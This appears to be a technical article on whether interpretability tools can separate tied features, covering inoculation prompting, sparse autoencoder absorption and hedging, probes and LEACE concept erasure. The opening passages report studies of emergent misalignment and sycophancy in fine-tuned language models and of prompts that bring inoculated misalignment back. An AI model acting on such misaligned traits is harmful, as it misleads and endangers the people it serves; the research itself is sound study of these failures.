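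The researchers tracked two habits, answering in Spanish and answering in capitals, while fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they inoculated against Spanish, the probability of an English answer in capitals soon rose close to 1, while the probability of a Spanish answer without capitals levelled off early. The habits separated less cleanly in GPT-4.1, which learned capitals less well when the researchers inoculated against Spanish.

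The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the misalignment in three datasets, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. The instruction's content matters, because a similar instruction about writing code, which did not mention errors, had no such effect.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 in a task with a misleading cue and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others. In the task about sycophancy, or flattering agreement, only instructions that elicited more sycophancy than the baseline worked, and three that elicited a lot of it still worked poorly.

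Inoculation changes when the trait appears but does not remove it from the model. Tan and colleagues could bring misalignment back in inoculated models with test-time instructions such as "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and did not ask for misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured this effect when the inoculation instructions used an invented word for a quarantined setting. On prompts like those in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 by default. It rose to 0.51 when the test prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Instructions that negated the original one often brought the behaviour back too.

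The behaviour's return may depend more on the model's activations than on the prompt's wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before it answered a test prompt with its activations in the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, from two behaviours in models of one family, and doesn't show that the activations cause the return. But it suggests that the fine-tuned model still has the trait and has tied it to a region of its activations.

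*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow that region. It puts the inoculating instruction on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and neutral instructions, unrelated statements or negations on the clean examples. This method can't be used on a dataset where the two traits occur together in every example, because it has no clean examples.

### Traits that the model can't yet tell apart

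All these repairs rely on a distinction that the model had before fine-tuning. Reading the autoencoder units requires a unit for gender that is not also a unit for nursing, and an inoculating instruction must evoke Spanish without capitals. Inoculation should work poorly when the instruction can't evoke the trait. None of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried elicited the unwanted behaviour in a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes three tasks designed so that the unwanted traits are hard to elicit, and its instructions elicited them only weakly.

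Tan and colleagues came closest to testing where the distinction comes from. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the instruction was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers that were always in Spanish and in capitals, with one of the two instructions added. "You are Bob" worked against Spanish about as well as an instruction that named Spanish, but it had no such effect on a model without the first stage of training. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the researchers don't explain why.

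In that first stage, the model saw each habit without the other. If Bob had always answered in Spanish and in capitals, "You are Bob" would have made both habits unsurprising, so the model would have had little reason to learn either as a general habit. A separate instruction for Spanish would still have worked, because the model had read Spanish without capitals long before. If two traits had occurred together in everything the model ever read, there would be no separate instruction for either one.

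## Can activations from training data show whether two cues are merged?

An instruction or an edit can target one of two cues only if the network distinguishes them. To check, researchers usually record a layer's activations on data that resembles the training data. If the cues are perfectly correlated in that data, no number of recordings can show whether the network distinguishes them.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. Network A encodes both the coin and the wall along (1, 0), so the cues are merged. Network B encodes the coin along (1, 0) and the wall along (0, 1). In each training example, both cues have the same size c. Network A's activations are (2c, 0) and network B's are (c, c), so each network's activations lie on a single line.

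The difference in direction between the two lines doesn't show which network merges the cues. A merging network that encodes both cues along (0.5, 0.5) also produces (c, c), like B. A separating network that encodes the coin along (1, 1) and the wall along (1, −1) produces (2c, 0), like A. The training activations determine only the sum of the two directions, and many pairs of directions have the same sum.

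Decoupled inputs do distinguish A from B. The table gives the activations for cues of size 1.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Coin alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wall alone | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

A coin alone produces the same activations in both networks. In a linear layer, testing the coin alone is still informative, because subtracting its activations from those for both cues together gives the wall's. With a ReLU this subtraction can fail, so it is safer to test each cue alone.

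If the cues have a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, the distinction between them is present in B's training activations, but it accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, as calculated earlier, so it is easy to miss.

### One unit for two features

A sparse autoencoder trained on network B's activations will usually find one feature where the network has two. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, a coefficient times the sum of the units' activations. Each unit's output direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty with tiny activations and long directions.

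Two units along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild (c, c) with a total activation of 2c, while a single unit along the diagonal needs only about 1.41c. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the single unit has a lower loss at any penalty strength. Versions that limit the number of active units also favour it. The autoencoder finds one unit in both networks, which is right for A and wrong for B.

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) made this argument for features that often, but not always, occur together. In Till's example, a layer has two common features and one rare feature, and the dictionary has three units. The units may represent the first common feature alone, the second alone, and the two together, leaving no unit for the rare feature.

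Suppose the penalty coefficient is 0.1, every feature has size 1, and the two common features occur together in 10% of inputs. A unit for the pair lowers the average loss by about 0.006. Leaving out the rare feature adds about 0.9 to the loss whenever that feature is on. The autoencoder therefore has a lower average loss if it uses a unit for the pair instead of the rare feature, as long as the rare feature is on in fewer than about 0.6% of inputs.

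### Autoencoders that learned combinations

A toy experiment in 2024 tested this kind of argument by training the network of Elhage and colleagues on four features, x1, x2, y1 and y2. Every input contained one x and one y, as a picture might contain one shape and one colour, and all four combinations were equally common. The hidden layer had two dimensions. The network represented x1 and x2 as opposite directions along one line, and y1 and y2 as opposite directions along a line at right angles to it.

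The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on this layer. When the x and the y in an input always had the same size, most units pointed along a combination, such as x2 with y1. Only one of the five autoencoders trained at one setting found any original feature. When the two sizes were independent, the autoencoders learned combinations almost every time.

Critics objected that the data did not determine which directions were the true features. When the sizes are equal, the activations lie on two diagonal lines, and a network whose features pointed along those diagonals would produce the same points. An autoencoder that finds the diagonals therefore describes the data correctly. The researchers accepted this for the equal-size data.

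The objection is weaker when the sizes are independent. The activations then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original directions, so its shape carries information about them. A method that looks for independent variables could use this information, but the sparsity penalty is slightly lower for units along the diagonals. For sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, four units along the original directions have an average total activation of 1, compared with 0.94 for four units along the diagonals.

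The researchers also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. With this data, the original directions had a clearly lower loss (0.63 against 0.77). The autoencoders found them more often but still not reliably, so part of the problem was that training did not reach the best solution.

Till had suggested fixing this with an extra penalty on units whose directions overlap. It didn't help in this experiment because the four diagonal directions are at the same angles to one another as the four original directions, so the penalty can't favour either set.

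### Splitting

Researchers often see several more specific units in a larger dictionary replace one unit in a smaller dictionary. They call this feature splitting. In an example from the AI company Anthropic that Till discusses, a dictionary of 512 units had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary of 16,384 units had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

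Anthropic's researchers suggested that larger dictionaries might be getting closer to the network's own fine-grained features. Till thinks the network more likely has one feature for "the" and others for the topic, and that larger dictionaries just have room for more combinations of these.

The training objective can favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data drawn from two round clusters of points. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed units had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two units. Splitting is therefore weak evidence of finer features in a network, though the test doesn't show that Anthropic's units were spurious.

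Some splits are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One autoencoder had separate units for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best single unit, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra unit raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by more than 0.03.

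### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues mainly studied a less visible problem that arises when one feature occurs only together with another. They trained autoencoders with four units on 50-dimensional activations built from four features, whose directions were at right angles to each other. One feature was on in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, each unit learned one of them.

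The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common feature was present. When both were present, the common feature's unit stopped firing and the rarer feature's unit reconstructed both. They call this feature absorption. It has the same cause as the merging in network B, which is that one unit along the combined direction has a penalty of 1.41, while two separate units have a penalty of 2. The common feature kept its own unit because it still appeared without the rarer one in 20% of inputs.

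The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One unit appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

To check that this affected the model's output, the researchers set the "short" unit to zero while the model spelled the word. The model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, and no other unit had a comparable effect. After they removed the S direction from the unit, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the layer represented the first letter of "short" even though the unit that seemed to detect S was inactive.

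Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 0.35, but point out that this rate depends on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably misses cases, because it counts only those in which a single unit takes over completely. All the language-model tests concern first letters, so the rate for other kinds of feature could be quite different.

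Suppose some training images show a coin without a wall but none show a wall without a coin. An autoencoder trained on network B's activations would tend to learn one unit for "coin without a wall" and another for "coin and wall", but none for the wall itself. A researcher might conclude that the layer doesn't represent the wall, even though scaling the two units' directions and subtracting the first from the second would give the wall's direction.

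### Hedging

A dictionary that is too small causes a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-unit autoencoders on activations made from two features with orthogonal directions. The first feature was on in 25% of inputs. The table shows how often the second feature was on when the first was on and when it was off, and the resulting correlation coefficient.

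| Relationship | Second on when first is on | Second on when first is off | Correlation | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | The first feature |
| Second needs the first | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | The first plus some of the second, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | The first minus some of the second |

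They call this feature hedging, and it happens because the autoencoder is trained to reduce reconstruction error. A unit that switches on with the first feature reconstructs the activations best, on average, if it also supplies some of the second feature. The best amount is the average level of the second feature when the first is present minus its average level when the first is absent. This difference is 20% − 0% = 0.2 in the second row, 0.1 in the third and −0.1 in the fourth. It is zero when the features are independent, and the autoencoder's constant term then supplies the average amount of the second feature. For two cues that always occur together, the difference is 1, so the unit points exactly along the diagonal.

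A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing for the positively correlated features, because the mixing made the unit fire slightly more often. It did not help in the other two cases, where the mixing had no such effect. An autoencoder with two units recovered both features exactly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with a weak penalty.

That recovery is less reassuring for cues that nearly always agree, since the correlations were only 0.13 and −0.11. Suppose each of two cues is on in about half of the inputs. Ignoring the constant term, a dictionary with two units does better with a unit for the pair than with a unit for each cue when each cue occurs alone in fewer than about 0.06% of inputs, at the weaker penalty in the experiment. At the stronger penalty, which is 100 times larger, this threshold is about 5%. The stronger penalty, which prevented hedging between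 weakly correlated features, therefore makes the dictionary more likely to combine cues that nearly always agree.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and then adding 64 units. If an old unit had partly represented a feature that had no unit of its own, its direction should shift once the feature gets one. They compared the old units' shift along the new units' directions with their shift along random directions. Their control was an autoencoder trained for just as long without added units.

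They varied the dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 units. Hedging occurred in every dictionary but was much worse in small ones, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer. In one example, they added one unit, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old unit whose direction changed most had been responding to "rel", an attribute mainly used to link style sheets.

A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. A newer design, the matryoshka autoencoder, trains small dictionaries nested inside a larger one, which reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training improved several scores, but no single weighting removed both problems in toy data with features of unequal frequency.

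The result also depends on how many units the autoencoder can activate. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used five features, each on in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were on at a time. One feature was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder limited to an average of two active units recovered all five features, but one limited to 1.8 mixed the correlated feature into the units for the other four. In a real network, researchers don't know the correct number in advance.

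### Does a dictionary contain the network's own units?

Shi and colleagues point out that whether a merged unit is an error depends on what the dictionary is supposed to describe. If the network itself has merged two features, a dictionary with one unit for both describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the list of features in the data. Determining whether the network or only the dictionary merged them requires evidence about the network beyond how well the dictionary reconstructs its activations.

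In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues more generally that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation will probably find features that explain the statistics of the activations, rather than features that the network uses in its computations. A reader of the post replied that some structure, such as two independent sets of features, is visible in the activations alone. Apollo responded that the network may not use this structure, but agreed that its argument was not decisive.

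*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained on text without Wikipedia. If researchers train an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, the autoencoder may find a unit for Wikipedia's citation style, although nothing in training would have led the model to learn such a feature. The post argues that real features should be recognisable from the network's weights. It proposes a test in which someone has to tell five real features from five invented ones without access to the dataset.

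When two cues are perfectly correlated, Apollo's concern definitely applies, because a network that merges them and a network that separates them can produce identical activations on the training data. We could still tell the networks apart by their weights. If each cue has its own input variable, its direction in the first layer is a column of the weight matrix. If the cues are patterns of pixels, the practical way to find their directions is to run the network on inputs that contain one cue without the other.

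Experiments have also raised doubts about whether dictionaries find a unique set of units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller dictionaries missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the unit directions of a 49,152-unit dictionary. With 2,304 units, about four of them active per direction, it explained about 55% of the variance in those directions. Many units that seemed basic were therefore partly combinations of others. The researchers still consider the dictionaries useful and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

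Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the units in one dictionary had a close match in another of the same size trained from different starting weights. Such matches wouldn't help show whether tied cues are merged, though, since every autoencoder trained on network B's activations would tend to find the same diagonal.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. In separate tests on language models, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common measures. A high score on those measures therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's features. But neither result shows that an autoencoder's units are useless, and Marks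 and colleagues used such units to remove a misleading gender cue.

### Probes trained on tied labels

A researcher who already knows which cues to look for can use probes instead of a dictionary, but probes trained on tied cues have a similar problem. The coin and the wall always appear together in the training images, so their labels are identical, and the "coin probe" and the "wall probe" are the same classifier.

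On network A, a linear probe with weights (0.5, 0) recovers c correctly from the activations (2c, 0). On network B, the probe is the same as the earlier two-weight model, and its minimum-norm solution, (0.5, 0.5), recovers c correctly from (c, c). Both probes are perfect on the training data, and both always output 0.5 when tested on a coin alone or a wall alone.

Training a probe on tied cues and testing it on decoupled inputs isn't enough to show whether a layer merges the cues, because the probe on network B fails that test even though the layer keeps the cues fully separate. A coin probe trained on decoupled inputs would learn the weights (1, 0) on network B and read the coin perfectly, while no probe on network A could distinguish a coin alone from a wall alone.

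A further problem is that probes using only a few neurons can select arbitrarily among correlated inputs. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) restates an older result that this happens with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, a common way to make a probe sparse. On network B, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same penalty, so the probe might select either neuron, and a researcher could mistake it for the only one that matters. Adding a penalty on squared weights favours the equal split, which is reproducible but still doesn't separate the cues.

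*Probing the Probes* (2025) found related problems with real concepts by comparing ordinary concept probes with probes deliberately trained to detect features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. The ordinary probes often had high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also warns that probes detect correlations, not necessarily the variables a network uses.

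### What a fair probe test needs

Probes need to be trained and tested on inputs in which the cues are decoupled. These inputs also shouldn't contain other signs of which cues are present. For example, if a researcher removes coins from images by painting over them, a probe might learn to detect the paint.

Overall accuracy can mislead even on balanced data, so the accuracy to report is the one on images where the cues disagree. Suppose a quarter of the images show neither cue, a quarter the coin alone, a quarter the wall alone and a quarter both, and network A gives these groups the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). A coin probe can correctly classify the images with neither cue or both, but the coin-only and wall-only images have the same activations, so it gets only one of those groups right. It scores 75% overall although the cues are completely merged. On the images where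 the cues disagree, it scores 50%, which is chance, while a probe on network B scores 100%.

It also helps to test each probe on the other cue's labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with linear probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, for concepts such as a text's topic and sentiment. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on unrelated ones, as expected if the probes had learned independent representations. This check is uninformative on a diagonal dataset, because the two cues have identical labels.

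An untrained copy of the network is a necessary baseline, because Hermann and Lampinen could read so much from random weights. If a probe does no better on the trained layer than on the untrained one, its success shows that the cues are distinguishable there, but not that the network learned to distinguish them. If it does worse, training has removed part of the distinction. A separate control checks the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang found that probes can reach high accuracy on random control tasks, so a powerful probe may succeed by memorising its examples. Testing on new images, including shapes or positions absent from the probe's training data, reduces this risk.

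Researchers also have to run the test at several layers, because a network may separate two cues early and merge them later. If probes can distinguish a coin from a wall at the third layer, but even nonlinear probes cannot at the sixth, the network has most likely merged the two cues somewhere in between. In a network with connections that skip layers, the distinction could still be carried past the sixth layer, so the failure is evidence about that layer only.

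## Why can no internal edit separate cues that have been merged?

Suppose a layer produces the same activations for an image with a coin and no wall as for an image with a wall and no coin. The later layers receive only these activations, so the network gives the same output for both images. An edit at that layer calculates new activations from the old ones. Since the old ones are identical for both images, the new ones are too, and the outputs stay equal.

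Let h(x) be the layer's activations for input x, e the edit and g the rest of the network. The edited network outputs g(e(h(x))). If h is the same for a coin alone and a wall alone, the output is the same for both, whatever e and g are. This holds whether the edit adds a direction, removes one or follows a complicated nonlinear rule. Retraining the later layers changes only g, so it doesn't help. An edit that adds random noise makes the outputs vary, but they have the same distribution for both images.

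Edits can still change behaviour, but none can make the agent respond to coins without also responding to walls, or the reverse. Removing the merged direction might make the agent ignore both, and strengthening it might make the agent run faster towards either.

Coins and walls appear in many positions and sizes, so two images rarely give exactly the same activations, and the argument has to compare frequencies instead. If coin-only images and wall-only images produce each pattern of activations equally often, no edit can make the output distinguish them better than guessing. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which implies that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. *LEACE* (2023), which develops a method for removing concepts from activations, uses the same principle.

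### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the two sets of activations are identical. Even a small difference may let an edit separate the cues, depending on how much else varies in the layer.

The argument also requires that no information bypasses the layer on its way to the output. Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and an agent with memory can carry information forward from earlier frames. In a transformer, two images may give the same activations for one token and different ones for another. To apply the argument, we have to include everything the network passes forward at that point.

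Finally, the edit must not use outside information about the input. If a researcher looks at each image and subtracts a direction only when there is a coin, the outputs for coins and walls will differ, but the researcher, not the network, has told them apart. Some published methods also depend on outside information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that removes a patient attribute from medical image data and needs to know that attribute for every image.

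Activation patching also brings in information, because the researcher chooses which image to copy activations from. But if one image shows only a coin and the other only a wall, a layer that has merged the two cues produces the same activations for both, so copying them between images changes nothing.

### Three pairs of directions

If a layer has two activations and represents both the coin and the wall with the direction (1, 0), a later layer that multiplies the activations by weights w1 and w2 gets w1 for either cue. If we want an output of 1 for a coin and 0 for a wall, we get the smallest average squared error by outputting 0.5 for both.

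Now suppose the coin has the direction (1, 0.05) and the wall (1, −0.05), and the second activation also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether the second activation is positive. Each cue lies half a standard deviation from zero, so this gives the right answer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No edit can raise that figure. For example, multiplying the second activation by 20 increases the gap between the cues from 0.1 to 2, but it also increases the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 2.

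The cosine between these two directions is 0.995 at any noise level. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same check would be wrong on fewer than one in a million images. Whether cues are merged for practical purposes therefore depends on how large the difference between them is relative to the noise.

A trained network usually has no random noise, so the noise in this example stands for the effects of everything else in the image. If other activations encode those effects, later layers can subtract them and do better than 69%. An agent with memory could also average 16 frames of the same scene and, if the noise in each were independent, be right about 98% of the time.

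If the coin has the direction (1, 0) and the wall (0, 1), an edit can remove the wall without changing the coin's part. Setting the second activation to zero changes the activations for a coin and a wall together from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the same as for a coin alone.

This edit only works as intended if the researcher knows that the second activation belongs to the wall. When the cues always occur together, both activations are on in the same training images, with the same size. If the agent stops running to the right when a researcher sets one of them to zero, the training images don't show whether it has lost the coin or the wall. An image with only a coin would show which activation responds to the coin.

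Position can also sometimes show which cue a channel responds to. In a convolutional layer, activations keep their place in the image, so a researcher can see whether a channel responds where the coin is or where the wall is. *Understanding RL Vision* labelled its features this way. The method doesn't work for the colour and shape of one object, because they occupy the same pixels.

### When the directions overlap

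Most pairs of directions are neither identical nor at right angles. Suppose the coin's direction is (1, 0) and the wall's is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Moving the activations by 1 along the coin's direction raises the coin reading by 1 and the wall reading by 0.8.

Removing the coin's direction has a similar side effect. An image with only a wall gives (0.8, 0.6), and the removal leaves (0, 0.6). The reading along the wall's direction falls from 1 to 0.36, although the image contained no coin.

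A researcher who knows both directions can avoid this by pushing along (0.6, −0.8), which doesn't affect the reading of the wall because it is at right angles to the wall's direction. Each unit of this push raises the reading of the coin by only 0.6, so raising it by 1 takes a push of about 1.67. In general, the push has to be 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as one along the coin's own direction, where c is the cosine between the two cues' directions. That is about 7 times as large at a cosine of 0.99 and about 22 times at 0.999. Pushes of that size can move the activations far outside the range that later layers received in training. At a cosine of 1, the cues are merged, and no push of any size can change one reading without changing the other.

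*Spectral Superposition* extends this from pairs to whole sets of features. It uses the example of a layer with three activations and five features: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The directions for rock, paper and scissors are 120 degrees apart in one plane, as in the earlier example of interference. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to that plane. Pushing the activations towards rock therefore lowers the readings of paper and scissors but does not change those of heads and tails.

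To find such groups in a trained network, the paper multiplies the matrix of feature directions, W, by its own transpose. The product, WWᵀ, doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed. Each set of directions that it stretches by the same factor is called an eigenspace. In the example, the factor is 1.5 in the plane of rock, paper and scissors and 2 along the line of heads and tails. Features in different eigenspaces don't interfere with each other, so the side effects of editing a feature stay within its group.

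The paper trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each and found that they used nearly all of their capacity. It proves that when a network uses all of its capacity, each feature lies within a single eigenspace. The paper acknowledges that it checked capacity only in toy models, and nobody has yet shown the same result for large models.

These factors alone don't reveal merging. If heads and tails shared one direction instead of pointing in opposite ones, the factor along that line would still be 2, because the calculation squares each direction, which removes its sign. The dot product between the two directions does distinguish the cases, since it is −1 for opposite features and 1 for merged ones.

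### Erasing one of two tied cues

Concept erasure is meant to remove one property from a network's activations while keeping as much of the rest as possible. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to each activation having zero covariance with the concept's label. The method makes this covariance zero with the smallest possible edit of the form Px + b, where x is the activations, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

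*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to erase a concept, which removes a direction from its activations, is a special case of *LEACE* when the activations have a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlation with each other.

Suppose we use *LEACE* to erase the coin from the layer with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half the training images contain both the coin and the wall, and the other half contain neither. The coin and wall labels are therefore identical, so both have the same covariance with the activations, (0.25, 0.25).

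| Image | Activations before | Activations after erasing "coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Coin and wall | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Coin alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wall alone | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

On images like those in training, the edit erases the wall together with the coin. But it does not change images with only a coin or only a wall, so a classifier can still tell them apart. The edit removes what the cues have in common and keeps the difference between them. A researcher who wanted to remove the coin and keep the wall would achieve neither. If the layer had merged the cues, images with both cues, either one or neither would all have the same activations after the edit.

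The damage shrinks slowly as the cues agree less often. Suppose they agree in 95% of images and we use *LEACE* to erase the wall. The first activation, which was 1 with a coin and 0 without, becomes 0.55 for an image with both cues and 0.45 for one with neither. In the 95% of images where the cues agree, the gap between images with and without a coin falls from 1 to 0.1. The gap between an image with only a coin and one with only a wall grows to 1.9.

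He and colleagues derive this pattern more generally. They call the cue being kept the "task" and the cue being erased the "attribute". β is the rate of positive task labels when the attribute is present minus the rate when it is absent, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 in the example. Under simplifying assumptions about how a linear score varies, erasure multiplies the score gap between positive and negative examples by 1 − β for examples that follow the association and by 1 + β for examples that go against it. As β approaches 1, nearly all examples follow the association, and a linear classifier can do no better than chance on them.

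They also prove that some leakage is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score predicted the task and carried no information about the attribute beyond what the task label gives. Its average would still differ between images with and without the attribute, because the task label is positive more often in one group. Erasing the attribute from the whole dataset makes those averages equal. So if the activations still carry a linear signal for the task after erasure, they must also carry information about the attribute among images with the same task label.

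### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax, and β was about 0.77.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference between images with and without a tube, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. The table gives the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how well the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier detects tubes among images with the same diagnosis.

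| Activations | Pneumothorax, linear classifier | Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | Tube, same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

After *LEACE*, the linear classifier also detected treated pneumothoraces less well than untreated ones, as the formula with 1 − β predicts. The nonlinear classifier's performance dropped only a little, so the edit had mostly hidden the information about pneumothorax from linear classifiers without destroying it. The same was true of the tube, which a nonlinear classifier could still detect fairly well after either edit.

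TC-LEACE depends on the images in which the two labels disagree, and only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. The analysis assumes that all four combinations of tube and pneumothorax labels occur. If every pneumothorax came with a tube and no other image had one, images with the same diagnosis would never differ in whether they showed a tube, so TC-LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. LEACE would remove both cues from ordinary images.

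### Telling the edit what to keep

Another approach is to specify which cue the edit should preserve. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for an edit P that sends the covariance with the unwanted concept to zero and leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. When the two labels coincide, both covariances are the same vector v, so P would have to satisfy both Pv = 0 and Pv = v, which is impossible unless v is zero. Their theorem assumes that the two covariances don't overlap in this way.

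They tested their method on biographies, varying how closely being a professor was tied to being male. As the tie grew stronger, *LEACE* removed more of the profession signal, and their method did better on a test set without the tie.

Holstege and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier is refitted without a penalty on its weights, all edits that remove the same directions from the activations lead to identical predictions. Their method's advantage therefore does not come from extra information in the edited activations. The method helps when the classifier has such a penalty, or when the rest of the model is frozen.

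Researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from a frozen Llama 2 7B language model while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. Before editing, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This fell to 12.1 with LEACE and rose to 24.3 with the researchers' own method. Both edits removed most of the effect of the stereotype score. The edits could treat stereotypes and facts differently because the two scores differ across professions. For example, "plumber" has a strong male stereotype, while "waiter" is male by definition.

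A failed erasure can also mislead researchers about what a network uses. An older method repeatedly trains a probe to predict the concept and removes the probe's direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that when the concept and the task are correlated, the probe can rely on the task's features. In an extreme case, the first removal damages those features and leaves the concept's own features untouched. Task accuracy then drops, and researchers who use such drops to test whether a classifier relies on the concept would conclude that it did.

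### An edit that produced an unseen combination

Some edits do make a network treat two cues separately in a combination absent from its training data. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of circles labelled with numbers for colour and size. They trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could generate small blue ones.

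With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs could produce small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never could. Park and colleagues then edited the vector into which the model converts the colour and size numbers, strengthening the component for blue and weakening the component for large. With this edit, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. A more extreme blue in the prompt also worked from about the same point in training.

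The researchers tried several strengths for each method, and for the stronger prompts they report the best result, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. But no strength worked until around 6,000 steps. They conclude that the models learn to vary colour and size separately at about that point, and only later learn to do so from ordinary prompts.

In a test on faces, the training photographs showed men with and without hats, but women only without hats. Ordinary prompts did not produce women with hats at any point in 2 million training steps, but internal edits did.

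These results don't conflict with the argument about merged cues, because colour varied among the large circles in the training pictures and size varied among the red ones. If the three kinds of picture were equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "small" was only −0.5. If the training set had contained only large red and small blue circles, it would not have shown which of the model's inputs controlled colour and which controlled size. The model also received colour and size as separate numbers, and the edit acted close to that input.

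*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, states that a model needs at least four kinds of picture to learn to change each of three properties with two possible values. Each kind differs from another in a single property. Models trained this way could generate combinations they had never seen.

Park and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompts tie two properties together. The training pictures were now red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and the test was to generate a blue triangle. For some of the red triangles, the researchers removed the colour from the prompt, so that "triangle" alone came to imply red. When they removed no colours, the model correctly drew a blue triangle. As they removed the colour from more prompts, the triangle it drew turned purple and finally red.

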